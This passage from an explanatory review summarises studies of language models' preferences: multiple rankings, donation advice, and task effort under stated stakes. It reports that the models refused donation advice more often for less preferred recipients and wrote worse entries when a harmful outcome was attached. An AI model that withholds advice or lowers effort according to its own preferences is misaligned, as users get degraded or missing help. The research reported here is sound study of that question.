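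On a single pair, such switching looks like ordinary repeat noise, because D would be 0.44, the same as for a model that has one ranking and picks x over y two thirds of the time. A researcher might tell the two models apart by asking for a ranking of all three options in one reply. The switching model would give only three of the six possible orders, while independent noise in the scores would produce all six.

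To test the idea on existing choices, the researchers fitted a utility model that had up to five sets of scores and allowed for random picks. In most cases, it predicted held-out pairs as well as or better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with the biggest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, though. Chawla and colleagues also found them for city populations, where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Switching between rankings also doesn't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one set of scores for the Moral Machine, yet its choices still broke the transitivity rule more than the simulations allowed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate multiple rankings from noise correlated across comparisons,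 and that they have no independent evidence that the fitted rankings exist inside the models.

### Advice, refusals and effort

A preference can also hold across questions and still have little effect on what a model does elsewhere. Slama and colleagues measured five unnamed frontier models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations. For half of the recipients, the order implied by paired choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with a ranking that the model wrote in a single reply. That is far better agreement than Hung found between forced choice and the points games, but the two formats involve almost the same question, as do Hung's forced choice and self-prediction.

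The preferences predicted advice closely. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the rankings from the models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they preferred less. But advising on a donation is a choice between the same options, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to follow their own preferences.

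Task performance is further removed from the original choice. The models answered 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short texts, and the prompt said that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, and two showed no relationship. The fifth tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, but this was significant only on a second set of questions. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they tested too few tasks to detect a small effect.

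Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better for outcomes they rank highly, since writing quality leaves more room for effort than a yes-or-no answer. They told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if its entry won. For each model, they compared entries written for outcomes in the top and bottom thirds of its own ranking. A panel of language models that was not told the outcomes judged the entries in both orders. Zhou and Ackerman then changed the prompts in other ways to check that the models could produce better or worse work.

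| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first prompt, without ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for preferred outcomes is 48.7% to 53.6%, so they may have a small effect, but not one as large as the appeal for effort. Larger differences in utility produced no clear trend, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. The models did no better work when the outcome was saving 1,000 human lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

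A reader of the researchers' forum post, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, objected that the models can probably tell the competition is invented. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes did change the quality of work in the same competition, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a good reply to the claim that models ignore the stakes altogether. It is less convincing for good outcomes, because developers train models to avoid helping with harm whether or not a request looks genuine.

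The conclusion that preferences have no effect on effort may not hold for the outcomes models dislike most. Zhou and Ackerman included harmful outcomes that models had probably learned to avoid in training, and the models wrote worse entries when one was attached. They report a similar pattern in the post for policies with very low utility. The experiment gives no sign that models work harder for outcomes they like.

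### Changes that may belong to the preference

A preference can be real without affecting effort. Someone on a fixed salary may strongly prefer one charity to another and still proofread both charities' leaflets with equal care. Slama and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in models, because training rewards them for helping the user well whatever the task. They also suggest that the choices may instead reflect associations learned from text and affect only the model's answers. If developers weakened the training for helpfulness, performance should start to follow preferences under the first explanation but not under the second.

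Zhou and Ackerman draw the stronger conclusion that choices between pairs don't identify the kind of desires that motivate people and animals. Their results support this for the models and outcomes they tested. The results matter less for predicting what a model will recommend, since the models' donation advice closely followed their measured preferences.

Preferences can also depend on context. A person who prefers beer at a football match and wine at dinner isn't unreliable, and averaging the two into a mild preference for either would be a mistake. Trhlik and colleagues describe models' preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances", which treats the setting as part of the preference. Researchers can test this by checking whether retest disagreement and flip rates are low within each setting, and whether the choice changes in the same way whenever the setting returns.

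Consistency within each setting isn't enough to show a conditional preference, because a model that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent too. A change in answer reflects a conditional preference, rather than an error, only if the change in setting gives a reason to choose differently. Swapping the order of two tasks or reversing an answer scale gives no such reason. Writing for a different audience can be a reason to pick a livelier country, but not to change an answer about life expectancy. Yet Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences between settings in 31% of their comparisons on factual traits. Those differences are hard to describe as preferences of any kind.
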